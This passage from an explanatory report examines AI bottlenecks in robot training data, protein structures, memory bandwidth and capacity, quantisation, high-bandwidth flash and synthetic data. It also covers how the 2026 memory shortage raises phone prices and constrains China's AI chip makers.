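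DROID and Egocentric-100K both contain about seven hours of data per person, but DROID's collectors took a year to produce theirs, while a factory worker with a camera records seven hours in a single shift. Ma and colleagues estimate that even a low-cost station for teleoperating a robot costs about $20,000, and that all public robot data totals some 20,000 hours.

A million hours is 114 years, so the largest dataset grew about a hundredfold in the year after Goldberg's editorial. The gap is still almost 900-fold by Goldberg's measure, and none of the million hours shows a robot. Developers therefore train in two stages. The model first learns how hands and objects move from recordings of people, then learns to reproduce those movements with a particular robot from a smaller set of robot recordings.

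The second stage can be short. Generalist reports that its second model, GEN-1, needed about one hour of robot data per task and succeeded 99% of the time on average. On the same tasks, its predecessor averaged 64% and a model trained without the first stage averaged 19%. Generalist chose the tasks, mostly repetitive jobs such as folding boxes, and says that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

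### Do more hours make better robots?

Ma and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether human recordings can replace robot data. They trained the same model on up to 5,000 hours of either human video or robot recordings, then taught it 15 tasks from 1,500 robot demonstrations and measured its errors on 25 other tasks. With robot recordings the model soon stopped improving on the new tasks. With human video it kept improving along the line

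error = *a* − *b* × ln(hours)

where *a* and *b* are constants. The error on new tasks fell from 0.0234 with 100 hours to 0.0204 with 5,000. A law of this shape makes progress predictable but expensive. Fifty times as much video reduced the error by 13%, and an equal reduction would take another fifty times as much, or 250,000 hours.

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. Robots at fixed workstations repeat a small set of scripted movements, while people at home or at work handle many objects in many rooms. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) also found that adding variety to the recordings helped separately from adding hours.

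Dyna Robotics tested a much wider range. After further training on robot data, its models' score on 14 tasks rose with the amount of human video they had seen, according to topicqueue:

| Hours of human video | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | |
| 10,000 | 28% | 8 points |
| 100,000 | 45% | 17 points |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 8 points |

Dyna describes this as improvement without plateaus. The last tenfold increase in data improved results less than the one before, but with only 14 tasks the difference could be chance. One task, turning a key in a lockbox, went from 0% at 100,000 hours to 90% at a million, so the average does not show sudden jumps on individual tasks. Dyna designed and scored these tests itself and has not released the model.

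Xiaomi's experiment comes closest to the 10% test, because it varied both data and model size. When Xiaomi trained a model with 5 billion weights on 2,500 or 5,000 hours of recordings, the model began to memorise them, and its errors on new recordings rose again during training. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, the errors kept falling. Changing the model's size had less effect, and Xiaomi concluded that data was the main bottleneck. Xiaomi varied data eightfold but model size only fourfold, which slightly biases the comparison towards data. Generalist found that model size mattered below a certain point. Its model with 1 billion weights stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion continued to benefit from more data.

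Generalist's heading is therefore right in one sense, because developers can now collect enough data to make large models worthwhile. But it seems that more data would still improve the robots most, and Generalist itself keeps collecting it.

### Protein structures at $100,000 each

In biology, the slow step is often preparing something to measure. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. A protein's sequence is cheap to read because it follows from the DNA, and public databases contain more than 200 million sequences. Measuring the shape is much harder. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured shapes, has collected about 250,000 since 1971 and grows by roughly 15,000 a year. The archive's American branch estimates that measuring one again would cost about $100,000 on average.

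To determine a protein's structure by X-ray crystallography, the traditional method, biologists produce the protein, purify it and try to grow it into a crystal, which can take months and often fails. Once they have a crystal, they can record the X-ray data within minutes. By Amdahl's law, a faster detector can save no more than the time spent recording. If the crystal takes three months and the recording one minute, a detector ten times as fast saves 54 seconds.

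DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, on about 170,000 protein structures determined in laboratories. At $100,000 each, those structures cost $17 billion to determine. The final training run took a few weeks on 128 processor cores, which would probably have cost well under a million dollars to rent. DeepMind could easily have afforded ten times the compute, but doubling the number of structures would have taken eleven years at the current rate.

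AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million protein shapes, so a model can end the data shortage that limited it, but AlphaFold did this for only one kind of measurement. Measuring how tightly a drug binds to a protein, or what it does in a patient, takes separate experiments, and far fewer of those results are public.

### Why recordings pile up while training data runs short

Even on the web, only a small part of what is stored is useful for training. Villalobos and colleagues note that code and scripts make a web page 10 to 20 times as large as its text. If 10–40% of the text is good enough, between 0.5% and 4% of the bytes end up in a training set. An even smaller share of video is useful for training robots, because most of it doesn't show anyone handling objects.

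The remaining data usually lacks the actions. *SALA* (2026) points out that recordings of people are cheap because they need no robot, but for the same reason they contain no robot commands. Software can estimate the position of a hand from video, and NVIDIA's collection includes head and hand tracking to make this easier. O'Shei notes that the force in each joint and the feeling of contact are still missing. Handheld grippers, like those Xiaomi used, record movements that a robot's gripper can copy, but a person has to carry them.

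Poor labels can make additional video useless. In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), a robot attempted three tasks 20 times each after training on different amounts of human video. With labels based on tracked hand movements, its success rate rose from 55% without video to 75% with 3,000 hours, then fell back to 55% with 5,000. With labels that a model inferred from changes in the picture, it reached 85% with 5,000 hours. The whole fall came from one task, so it is weak evidence that more video does harm. But both versions were trained on the same amount of video, so labels account for most of the final difference. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports no such fall with hand-movement labels up to 7,831 hours, so the quality of the tracking probably matters more than the labelling method.

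Labelling footage well costs more than recording it. An unnamed industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) estimated that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. At those prices, a million hours would cost roughly $100 million, with less than a fifth of that going to recording. This is one person's estimate, and automation may bring the cost down quickly. Xiaomi used an AI model to describe its 100,000 hours of recordings in about two weeks, which made much of the labelling a compute task.

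Getting permission to use private text is hard to automate. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of text, about twice as much as the indexed web. Training on private messages would violate their writers' privacy and would probably be illegal in many places. The text is also divided among competing companies. Even if a developer could use all of it, text would run out only about a year and a half later, because demand grows so fast.

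Genetic data has several of these problems. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2015 forecast that sequencing would produce 2 to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. Any two people's genomes are about 99.9% identical, so most of each new genome repeats data already in the archives. A genome also doesn't show which diseases a person will develop, so researchers need medical records too, which are as slow to collect as other patient data.

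## How far can one resource stand in for another?

Engineers can often work around a shortage of one resource by using more of a plentiful one, such as by doing extra arithmetic to save memory. Most of these substitutions give a one-time gain, after which the scarce resource improves as slowly as before, but a few could change the growth rate.

At the rates Gholami and colleagues measured, the gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth widens 1.875-fold every two years. If a technique cuts the bytes a program moves by a factor *k*, it offsets the growth of the gap for

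years = 2 × ln *k* ÷ ln 1.875

If the gap grows by 37% a year, an eightfold saving offsets it for about 6.6 years and a twofold saving for about 2.2 years. At the slower rates Epoch AI found for chips at fixed precision, an eightfold saving would last about 16 years. Offsetting the faster growth permanently would require the saving to grow by 37% a year too.

### Recomputing intermediate results

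Each training step takes two passes through a model's layers. The forward pass computes a prediction, and the backward pass works out how to adjust each weight. The backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations, so the chip normally stores them. It can instead discard most of them and recompute them when needed.

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, counted the activations in one layer of a language model:

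bytes per layer = *s* × *b* × *h* × (34 + 5 × *a* × *s* ÷ *h*)

Here *s* is the number of tokens in a text, *b* the number of texts, *h* how many numbers represent each token and *a* the number of attention heads. GPT-3 has 96 layers, 96 heads and an *h* of 12,288. For one text of 2,048 tokens, the second term in the brackets is 80, and the activations take up 275 GB.

Storing only the input to each layer reduces the memory needed for intermediate results to about 5 GB, but the chip then has to repeat the whole forward pass. That adds about a third to the arithmetic, and NVIDIA's training runs took 30–40% longer. A better choice is to recompute only the attention results that are large but quick to calculate. This uses 70% less memory than storing everything and adds 2.7% to the arithmetic.

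NVIDIA also split some activations among chips that had previously each stored a full copy. Together, the two changes cut activation memory about fivefold and added only 2–4% to the time per layer. Gholami and colleagues cite an earlier method that saved as much memory but required 20% more arithmetic, though it used only recomputation.

Recomputation gives a one-time gain in memory capacity. It can't shrink the weights or the values the optimizer stores for each weight, so these soon make up most of the memory still in use.

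### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. In a common 4-bit method, 128 neighbouring weights share a scale factor, and each weight becomes one of 16 levels:

weight ≈ scale × level

The chip reads the 4-bit levels and converts them to 16-bit numbers just before it multiplies. It does the same arithmetic but moves just over a quarter as many bytes. The saving is less than fourfold because the scale factors take up some space and developers usually leave parts of the model at 16 bits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a 3.4-fold saving for coding agents with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. However, one of the models relied much more on running and revising its programs instead of solving problems at the first attempt.

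*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared several quantisation methods on reasoning models. The ranges in the table show the spread of results across these methods. Most of the tests had 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

| Model | Bits per weight | Average score on reasoning tests | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
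| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 16 | 72.5% | |
| | 4 | 61–73% | +5% to +43% |
| | 3 | 46–67% | +25% to +292% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion weights | 16 | 74.8% | |
| | 4 | 74–77% | +4% to +43% |
| | 3 | 64–75% | +19% to +60% |

At 4 bits, plain rounding lengthened the output most, while better methods lengthened it by only 4–14%. Even a modest increase can cancel the gain in speed. The 4-bit software produced each token 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, but the smaller model took 292 seconds to finish one test, compared with 285 at 16 bits.

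Longer reasoning also takes up memory, because the KV cache grows with every token. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights to 3 bits. Its score on a mathematics test fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, while the average length of its reasoning grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. In 52% of its errors, the model had reached the right answer but did not give it as its final answer. Making words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less likely shortened the reasoning of quantised models by 12–23%, usually with no loss of accuracy. Larger models were less affected, and one with 14 billion weights lost only 4 points on average at 3 bits.

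A model compressed to save memory can recover some of its lost accuracy by using more compute for extra attempts. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) tested a model with one bit per weight, which did clearly worse on its first attempt. Retries recovered the lost accuracy only where the model could still produce a correct solution. Retrying also requires a way to check the answers.

Developers can quantise the KV cache as well. *D-Quant* (2026) describes a method that uses 2.26 bits per number instead of 16, a sevenfold reduction. With this method, an 8-billion-weight model scored 86.5 on a test of long texts, compared with 87.3 at full precision.

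Gholami and colleagues put the saving from 4-bit quantisation at up to eightfold, measured from 32 bits. Developers who already use 16 or 8 bits can gain only fourfold or twofold by moving to 4, and the results at 3 bits suggest that going lower will not easily save much more.

### Models designed to need less memory

In grouped-query attention, several attention heads share one set of keys and values, so the model stores fewer of them. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights doesn't use sharing, and its key-value cache for 128,000 tokens would fill 68.7 GB at 16 bits, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights shares each set among four heads and needs 17.2 GB. DeepSeek's latent attention stores a compressed version of the keys and values, making the cache about ten times smaller than it would be without sharing.

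Sparse models reduce arithmetic and memory reads, but not the memory capacity needed to hold their weights. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights for each token, so at 16 bits per weight it reads 44 GB per token instead of 470 GB. But the next token may need different experts (the groups of weights the model selects from), so all of them have to be in memory. Kim, Jin and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Capacity*, note that the weights alone nearly fill six 80 GB H100s.

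Batching removes much of the saving in reading. Each layer of this model has 128 experts, and each token uses eight. If tokens chose experts at random, a batch of *N* tokens would use

share of experts = 1 − (1 − 8 ÷ 128)^*N*

If a model uses a sixteenth of its experts for each token and routes tokens at random, the average share of expert weights read in a step is 6% for one token, 64% for 16 and 87% for 32. A busy server reads nearly all the weights at every step, but each expert processes only a sixteenth of the tokens on average. To use each expert's weights as often as a dense model would, the server needs a batch 16 times as large, and therefore more memory for KV caches. Sparse models therefore make memory capacity scarcer. Designers have been making them sparser, from two of eight experts per token in Mixtral to eight of 256 in DeepSeek-V3.

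### Ordinary memory in place of HBM

Offloading moves data from HBM to slower, larger memory. In a hardware test reported in *MegaTrain*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model with 120 billion weights on a single H200. Their method needs at least 12 bytes per weight, so the chip's 141 GB of HBM could hold the data for fewer than 12 billion weights. They kept all the data in 1.5 TB of ordinary DRAM. The chip fetches one layer, does its arithmetic and sends back the corrections while the next layer arrives.

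Fetching a model's weights one layer at a time works for training because the chip can process many tokens with each layer. If the link carries 26 GB a second and the chip does 250 trillion operations a second, a batch of about 10,000 tokens makes the arithmetic take as long as the transfer. When the chip generates text for one user, it has to fetch all the weights again for each token. Sending 70 GB of weights over that link would take 2.7 seconds per token, compared with 21 milliseconds from an H100's HBM.

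Offloading also doesn't ease the shortage of compute. Training a 70-billion-weight model from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 5.9 × 10²³ operations, or about 75 years at 250 trillion operations a second. Yuan and colleagues therefore aim their system at people who want to adapt an existing model, which takes far less compute.

### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) would put a large, slower memory beside the processor. Ma and Patterson expect one stack to hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for HBM4, at the same read bandwidth. But each read takes microseconds instead of nanoseconds and fetches at least 4,096 bytes. A stack can also draw up to twice the power, and writing wears out the cells. They therefore recommend HBF for data that rarely changes, such as the weights of a finished model.

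Nobody can buy High Bandwidth Flash (HBF) yet. TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash* reported in August 2026 that the first specification allows 0.4 to 3.0 TB a second per stack. Sandisk has since finished designing its first HBF chip and plans to produce samples in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Sandisk спроектировала первый кристалл HBF и готовит выпуск образцов в 2027 году* (2026). The performance results that follow all come from simulations.

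Yu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving*, simulated servers that run AI agents. They compared chips with eight HBM stacks, the same chips with eight flash stacks added, and chips with flash in place of half the HBM. The simulations used a dense model, Qwen3-32B, and a sparse one, GLM-5.2, which also reads only selected parts of its KV cache.

| Stacks per chip | Dense model: total time | Dense model: energy | Sparse model, long texts: total time | Sparse model, long texts: energy | Sparse model, long texts: time per token |
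|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 HBM | baseline | baseline | baseline | baseline | 151 ms |
| 8 HBM + 8 flash | −21% | +16% | −84% | −62% | 282 ms |
| 4 HBM + 4 flash | +6% | +23% | −82% | −57% | 337 ms |

The extra memory capacity from high-bandwidth flash (HBF) lets a server handle more requests at once and keep more caches for later use. Each user gets tokens more slowly, but the whole workload finishes sooner. These results come from a simulator. Its predictions for a server without flash came within 4% of a real server's performance, but there is no HBF device to check the flash predictions against.

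How quickly flash wears out depends heavily on the software. The flash beside the dense model would have worn out in a year if requests were served in order of arrival. Yu and colleagues extended this to almost 14 years by giving priority to requests whose caches were already on the chip and keeping a tenth of the memory free. They assumed that each cell survives 100,000 writes; denser flash that survives 10,000 would last 1.4 years with the same software.

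*HBF Sucks?* reports the opposite result from simulations of four two-hour records of real traffic. Average response times became 2 to 5.5 times as long when HBF replaced ordinary flash drives as a store for KV caches. The HBF stacks displaced half or all of the processor's HBM. Requests had rarely waited for flash, so faster flash hardly helped. Writes also outnumbered reads in every record, which heated the stacks and wore them out.

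Much of the disagreement comes from whether flash adds to HBM or replaces it. When Yu and colleagues replaced half of the HBM with flash, their dense model slowed down too, but their sparse model finished much sooner, so the model and the caching software must also matter. Kim and colleagues report that a design that fetches experts from flash by two routes at once has 1.9 times the throughput of one that uses a single route. This doesn't show whether flash is worth adding, because both designs use it.

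Keeping model weights in high-bandwidth flash (HBF) could give a one-time capacity gain of about tenfold and also let capacity grow faster afterwards. Flash capacity still grows 26% a year, doubling every three years, according to Ma and Patterson, while DRAM density has grown about 7% a year. Bandwidth would not benefit from this trend, because it would still depend on the connections to the processor.

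### Moving arithmetic closer to memory

Chips filled with SRAM gain bandwidth but lose capacity, which is why Cerebras and Groq had to add DRAM. Processing in memory does the reverse by putting small processors on the DRAM chip, next to the memory cells. Ma and Patterson estimate that this gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt. But the processors take space from memory cells, and logic made in a DRAM factory is slow and uses a lot of power. Software also has to divide the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely exchange data, and a 70 GB model would need more than a thousand of them.

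Ma and Patterson prefer to keep processors and memory on separate chips placed very close together. This improves bandwidth per watt 2 to 5 times, less than putting both on one chip would, but each piece of the model can be 16 to 32 GB, so the same model needs only three to five pieces. One version puts the processor in the base of an HBM stack, which leaves bandwidth unchanged but cuts the power used to move data by a factor of two to three. Custom stacks with more connections could also raise bandwidth.

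Stacking could also speed up the growth of bandwidth. Vertical connections can cover a chip's whole area instead of only its edge, so engineers can fit in more of them as they learn to make them smaller. A stack is harder to cool, though, because it has less surface. Designers can reduce the heat by running the processor more slowly, which sacrifices little performance when the chip is generating text because its arithmetic units are mostly idle.

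### Simulation and synthetic data

Compute can replace some sensing by generating data. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, a racing drone trained mainly in simulation, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Simulation worked partly because engineers understand well how small rigid aircraft fly, and partly because the researchers used a little real flight data to correct the simulator.

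Generated text failed as a substitute for human text in a 2024 experiment led by Ilia Shumailov. The researchers trained a language model on human text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output for nine generations. Unusual content disappeared first, and by the end a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. Keeping a tenth of the human text in every generation's training data prevented most of the damage.

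The two processes differ in whether they bring in information from outside the model. Swift's simulator contained physics that people had already measured, while the later language models had only their predecessors' output to learn from. An automatic check can also supply outside information. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding it when its answers to mathematics and programming problems passed such a check, without showing it any worked solutions. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

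Where good rules or checks exist, useful data can grow along with compute, so this substitution can change the growth rate. Such rules and checks don't yet exist for much of what robots need to learn, such as handling cloth and soft objects. Better simulators will need more real measurements.

### Compression and processing inside the sensor

Compression uses arithmetic to save storage and network capacity. The video standards H.264 (2003), H.265 (2013) and H.266 (2020) each roughly halved the data needed for the same picture quality, but required much more arithmetic. A fourfold gain in 17 years is about 8.5% a year, which usefully adds to the growth of storage but is far too little to match the growth of compute.

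*Computation-Bandwidth-Memory Trade-offs* (Fan, Weng and Li, 2025) describes a more extreme method, in which the sender transmits only outlines and movements and an AI model at the other end generates the rest of the picture. In the paper's example, which is illustrative rather than measured, a hundred times as much arithmetic cuts the data sent to a quarter. If that relationship held at every scale, the data would shrink by 28% each time compute tripled. However, the generated details are guesses. Viewers of a film may not mind, but a company that trains robots on video needs to know what the hands in it actually did.

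Some sensors reduce data before it leaves the chip. Roy, in *AI is hitting a wall*, describes event cameras, which report only the pixels whose brightness changes. The saving depends on how many pixels change. Suppose an ordinary camera takes 30 pictures a second with a million pixels of one byte each, and an event camera needs 8 bytes to record where and when a pixel changed. If 1% of the pixels change between pictures, the event camera produces 2.4 megabytes a second instead of 30, but it produces more data than the ordinary camera if more than 12.5% change.

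Event-based sensing would benefit a fixed security camera much more than a camera on a moving car. Ordinary video compression already removes most of the repetition that event cameras leave out, so they save less storage than the raw figures suggest. Roy expects them to be useful mainly in devices such as rescue drones, which have to react quickly on little battery power. Switching to them gives a one-time gain, because the same repetition can't be removed twice.

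### What if developers spend the savings?

A common objection is that developers use every saving for larger models and longer texts, so the shortage returns. Gholami and colleagues observe that researchers designed larger models each time GPU memory grew. Every two years from 2018 to 2022, the largest language models grew 410-fold while the memory of a single chip doubled. At those rates, growth in model size would cancel out an eightfold saving in memory in about nine months.

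Published models have grown more slowly since then. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020, and the largest model tested in *HBF Sucks?* has 1.1 trillion. The length of text a model can handle has grown faster. GPT-3 could handle 2,048 tokens, and its cache for that many takes up about 10 GB at 16 bits. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights shares each set of keys and values among eight heads to save memory, but its cache for 128,000 tokens still takes up 43 GB.

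Whether a saving reduces the total demand for memory depends on how strongly use responds to cost. If memory were the only cost, a saving by a factor *k* would change the total memory needed by

*k*^(*ε* − 1)

where *ε* is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people use when the price falls. With an eightfold saving, an elasticity of 0.5 would cut the memory needed by 65%, while an elasticity of 1.5 would raise it 2.8-fold. Demand for memory soared in 2025 and 2026 although these techniques were already common, which fits an elasticity above 1. But AI models also became much more capable in those years, and people would have used them more even at a constant price.

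The objection is therefore probably right that savings won't end the shortage, but these savings still let us do more with the same memory. Without shared keys and values, Llama 3.1's cache for 128,000 tokens would take about 340 GB, more than a Rubin chip's entire memory.

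## How do the shortages affect who can run AI, and where?

The memory shortage falls hardest on buyers with little money or no long-term contract, and on Chinese companies, which US export controls keep from buying HBM openly. The largest American AI companies also pay more for memory, but they can outbid nearly everyone else.

### From memory to the price of a token

The earlier example of an H100 serving a 70-billion-weight model, with 10 GB left for KV caches, also shows how memory affects what users pay. Assume that renting the chip costs $2 an hour:

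cost per million tokens = $2 ÷ (tokens a second × 3,600 ÷ 1,000,000)

| Length of each text | Texts that fit | Tokens a second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 7 | 296 | $1.90 |
| 16,000 tokens | 3 | 129 | $4.30 |
| 32,000 tokens | 1 | 45 | $12.50 |
| 64,000 tokens | 0 | | |

Making the texts four times as long raises the cost of each token more than sixfold, and a text of 64,000 tokens doesn't fit in memory. Providers that spread a model over many chips have more memory, but long texts still take up space that could serve other users. A provider that is short of memory therefore has a reason to charge more for long texts or to cap their length.

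The supply of HBM has more effect than its price. If HBM makes up a tenth of the cost of owning and running a chip, doubling its price adds only 10% to the cost of a token. But a provider that can't get enough chips has to limit requests by raising prices, capping each customer's use or postponing products that need a lot of computing.

Providers seldom say which component they are short of, so it is hard to trace any particular limit to memory. A cap on requests can equally come from a lack of electricity or buildings. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) warned in February that memory shortages could delay data-centre projects and leave less room for AI services, but it did not describe particular delays. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports that some data-centre operators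 have bought memory and other chips before they had the power to run them, so more memory would not help those operators yet.

The clearest case of a price rise linked to memory is in China. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). If chips make up half the cost of a token, these increases raise that cost by 10–25%.

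### Why devices are more tightly bound

A data centre can batch many people's requests, but a phone has one user, so it has to read all the model's weights for each token. Its memory is also ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, is shared with other apps and can't be expanded after the phone is made.

Flagship phones use a low-power type of DRAM called LPDDR5X. Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) gives its top speed as 10,667 megabits a second, which is the rate for one data connection. With 64 connections, the usual number in a flagship phone, the bandwidth is

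10,667 megabits × 64 ÷ 8 = 85 GB a second

An H100 has about 40 times as much. Dividing the phone's bandwidth by the size of a model gives the highest speed at which it can generate text:

| Model, at 4 bits per weight | Size | Top speed | Share of 12 GB | Share of 8 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 1.5 GB | 57 tokens a second | 13% | 19% |
| 8 billion weights | 4 GB | 21 tokens a second | 33% | 50% |
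| 70 billion weights | 35 GB | 2.4 tokens a second | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |

Real speeds are lower, because no program gets the full bandwidth and the phone also has to read the KV cache. For Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, a 16-bit cache for 8,000 tokens adds about 1 GB, which reduces the top speed to 17 tokens a second. That is faster than most people read, but if a reasoning model writes 5,000 tokens before it answers, the user would wait about four minutes.

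A faster processor would hardly help. At 21 tokens a second, the 8-billion-weight model needs about 0.3 trillion operations a second, less than 1% of the capacity of a phone AI processor with a peak of 40 trillion. Faster memory would help more, and China Daily's *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026) reports that a flagship phone already uses LPDDR6, the next generation. Doubling a phone's memory bandwidth would let the same model generate up to 43 tokens a second, but the model would still take up a third of a 12 GB memory.

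Cars and robots can hold more memory than a phone, but they have to react on time. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, has 128 GB of memory and can read 273 GB a second, or about 27 GB in a tenth of a second. If a robot has to react within that tenth of a second and its model writes 20 tokens of reasoning before each movement, the computer has to read the model's weights 20 times, so they can't take up more than 1.4 GB. A car can't depend on a mobile connection to decide whether to brake, so it can't pass that decision to a data centre the way a phone can pass on a difficult request.

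### Fewer phones at higher prices

IDC published its latest forecast for phones and computers on 2 December 2026. The table combines figures from Gangwar (2026), *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, and TechSpot's account. The 2025 figure for PCs and the first two average prices are calculated from IDC's percentages.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion (−14.0%) | 953 million (−12.6%) |
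| Average phone price | $455 | $585 (+28.7%) | $682 (+16.5%) |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million (−13.9%) | 227 million (−11.2%) |

IDC names demand from AI data centres as the main cause of the shortages. It estimates that supply agreements and AI orders have tied up about half of available DRAM and flash capacity.

Cheap phones are affected most because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, IDC's account of its August forecast, put the rise in memory costs at over 300% in a year, which means they more than quadrupled. If a $150 phone contained $15 of memory and a $1,000 phone contained $40, quadrupling those costs would add $45 to the first, or 30% of its price, and $120 to the second, or 12%. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about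 180 million in 2027.

The average price also rises because fewer cheap phones are sold, as 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) points out. If phones under $200 cost $130 on average, the others averaged about $690 in 2025. Reducing the share of cheap phones from 42% to 19%, with no other change, would raise the overall average from $455 to about $585. More than half of the 50% rise that IDC forecasts from 2025 to 2027 may therefore come from the change in mix. This effect overlaps with that of price increases, though, since some phones leave the under-$200 group only because their price passes $200.

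Phone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026 according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), and 20% according to a preliminary Counterpoint estimate cited in Rojas (2026), *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*. Only Apple and Samsung gained market share. IDC's forecast for the full year changed from a 13.9% fall in May to 16.7% in August and 14% in December.

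Phone shipments are expected to fall most in poorer regions. In May, IDC (2026) forecast that shipments in 2026 would fall by 23% in the Middle East and Africa but by only 6.3% in North America, where 60% of the phones shipped early in the year cost more than $800.

Other industries buy the same memory. In June, a coalition of them warned of higher prices for cars, medical equipment and telecommunications (Uko, 2026, *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*).

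### AI moves off the device

Some manufacturers hold their prices down by installing less memory. iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026* cites IDC's example of a phone that had 12 GB a year earlier and might now have 8 GB at the same price. On such a phone, the 8-billion-weight model would take up half the memory instead of a third, and the operating system and other apps also need several gigabytes. A developer would probably have to choose a smaller model or run this one in a data centre.

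Computers face the same problem. Microsoft requires at least 16 GB for a Copilot+ PC, its label for machines that can run AI locally. According to Tech Newsday's *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026*, rising memory prices conflict with the industry's promotion of such machines and could reverse a decade-long trend of mid-range phones gaining the memory of flagships.

Scarce memory also favours data centres because people can share it there. A thousand phones that each hold a 4 GB model use 4,000 GB. If ten of their owners are generating text at any moment, a server needs one copy of the model and ten caches of about 1 GB each, or 14 GB in all. Even if each gigabyte of HBM takes four times as much factory capacity as ordinary DRAM, the server's memory takes about one-seventieth of the capacity that the phones' memory does. The real saving is smaller, since phones use the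 same memory for other apps and people who connect to a server usually want a larger model.

AI on devices will therefore probably spread more slowly and stay concentrated in expensive phones. In August, IDC expected iPhone shipments to fall by 1.3% in 2026 and Android shipments by 24.3%. People who can't afford a phone with enough memory can still use AI through a data centre, but they need a good connection and have to send their data to someone else's computer.

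### China and the HBM ban

In December 2024 the US government announced that companies would need a licence to send HBM to China. The rule covers stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB a second per square millimetre. A stack measures roughly 100 square millimetres, so the limit is about 200 GB a second per stack, roughly a tenth of the 2,000 GB a second that the HBM4 standard specifies. All the HBM in production at the time exceeded it. The rule also applies to memory that foreign companies make with American technology, so it covers Samsung and SK Hynix.

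Chinese buyers stocked up before the rule took effect. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped them 7 million stacks in December 2024, for about $1.4 billion. That is enough for 875,000 AI chips with eight stacks each, as in Huawei's Ascend 910C. The average price of about $200 per stack suggests that many were older, smaller types. Such a stockpile delays a shortage but can't support growth for long.

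Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume. Huawei sells chips with HBM under its own name but doesn't disclose who makes the memory, so outsiders can't tell how much more Huawei can get.

China's main hope for producing advanced AI memory is CXMT, its largest memory maker. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people who said that the company would start producing HBM3E, the generation used in NVIDIA's H200 and B300, although as few as 20% of its chips were usable. Popa puts the usable share at 20–30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. At 25%, CXMT has to make about 2.8 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of usable ones. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older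 HBM3.

Much of the difficulty may lie in stacking. CXMT's ordinary phone memory matches the speed of its foreign rivals' products, according to Yicai. If all the losses came from stacking eight layers, a yield of 25% would mean a success rate of 84% per layer, and 70% would mean 96%:

0.84⁸ = 0.25  0.96⁸ = 0.72

Raising the rate from 84% to 90% would lift CXMT's yield to 43%, so output could improve quickly once its engineers find the main faults. Reuters' *Chinas CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips the Information reports* reports that CXMT plans to expand production in 2027 and that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip company T-Head are testing its memory.

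Chinese companies have bought HBM through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price, according to Popa's account of the Reuters report. Chinese AI developers also use models that need less memory, but not all of this is a response to the rule. DeepSeek published its compressed KV cache in May 2024, seven months before the US announced the rule.

### Is memory China's main limit?

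Reuters' sources said Chinese chip designers can't get enough advanced memory to raise output. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* also calls advanced memory a key constraint on the country's AI processors. The designers' behaviour fits this view. They pay several times the usual price for HBM, or accept a supplier that discards most of what it makes, which would be wasteful if they had no processors to pair with the memory.

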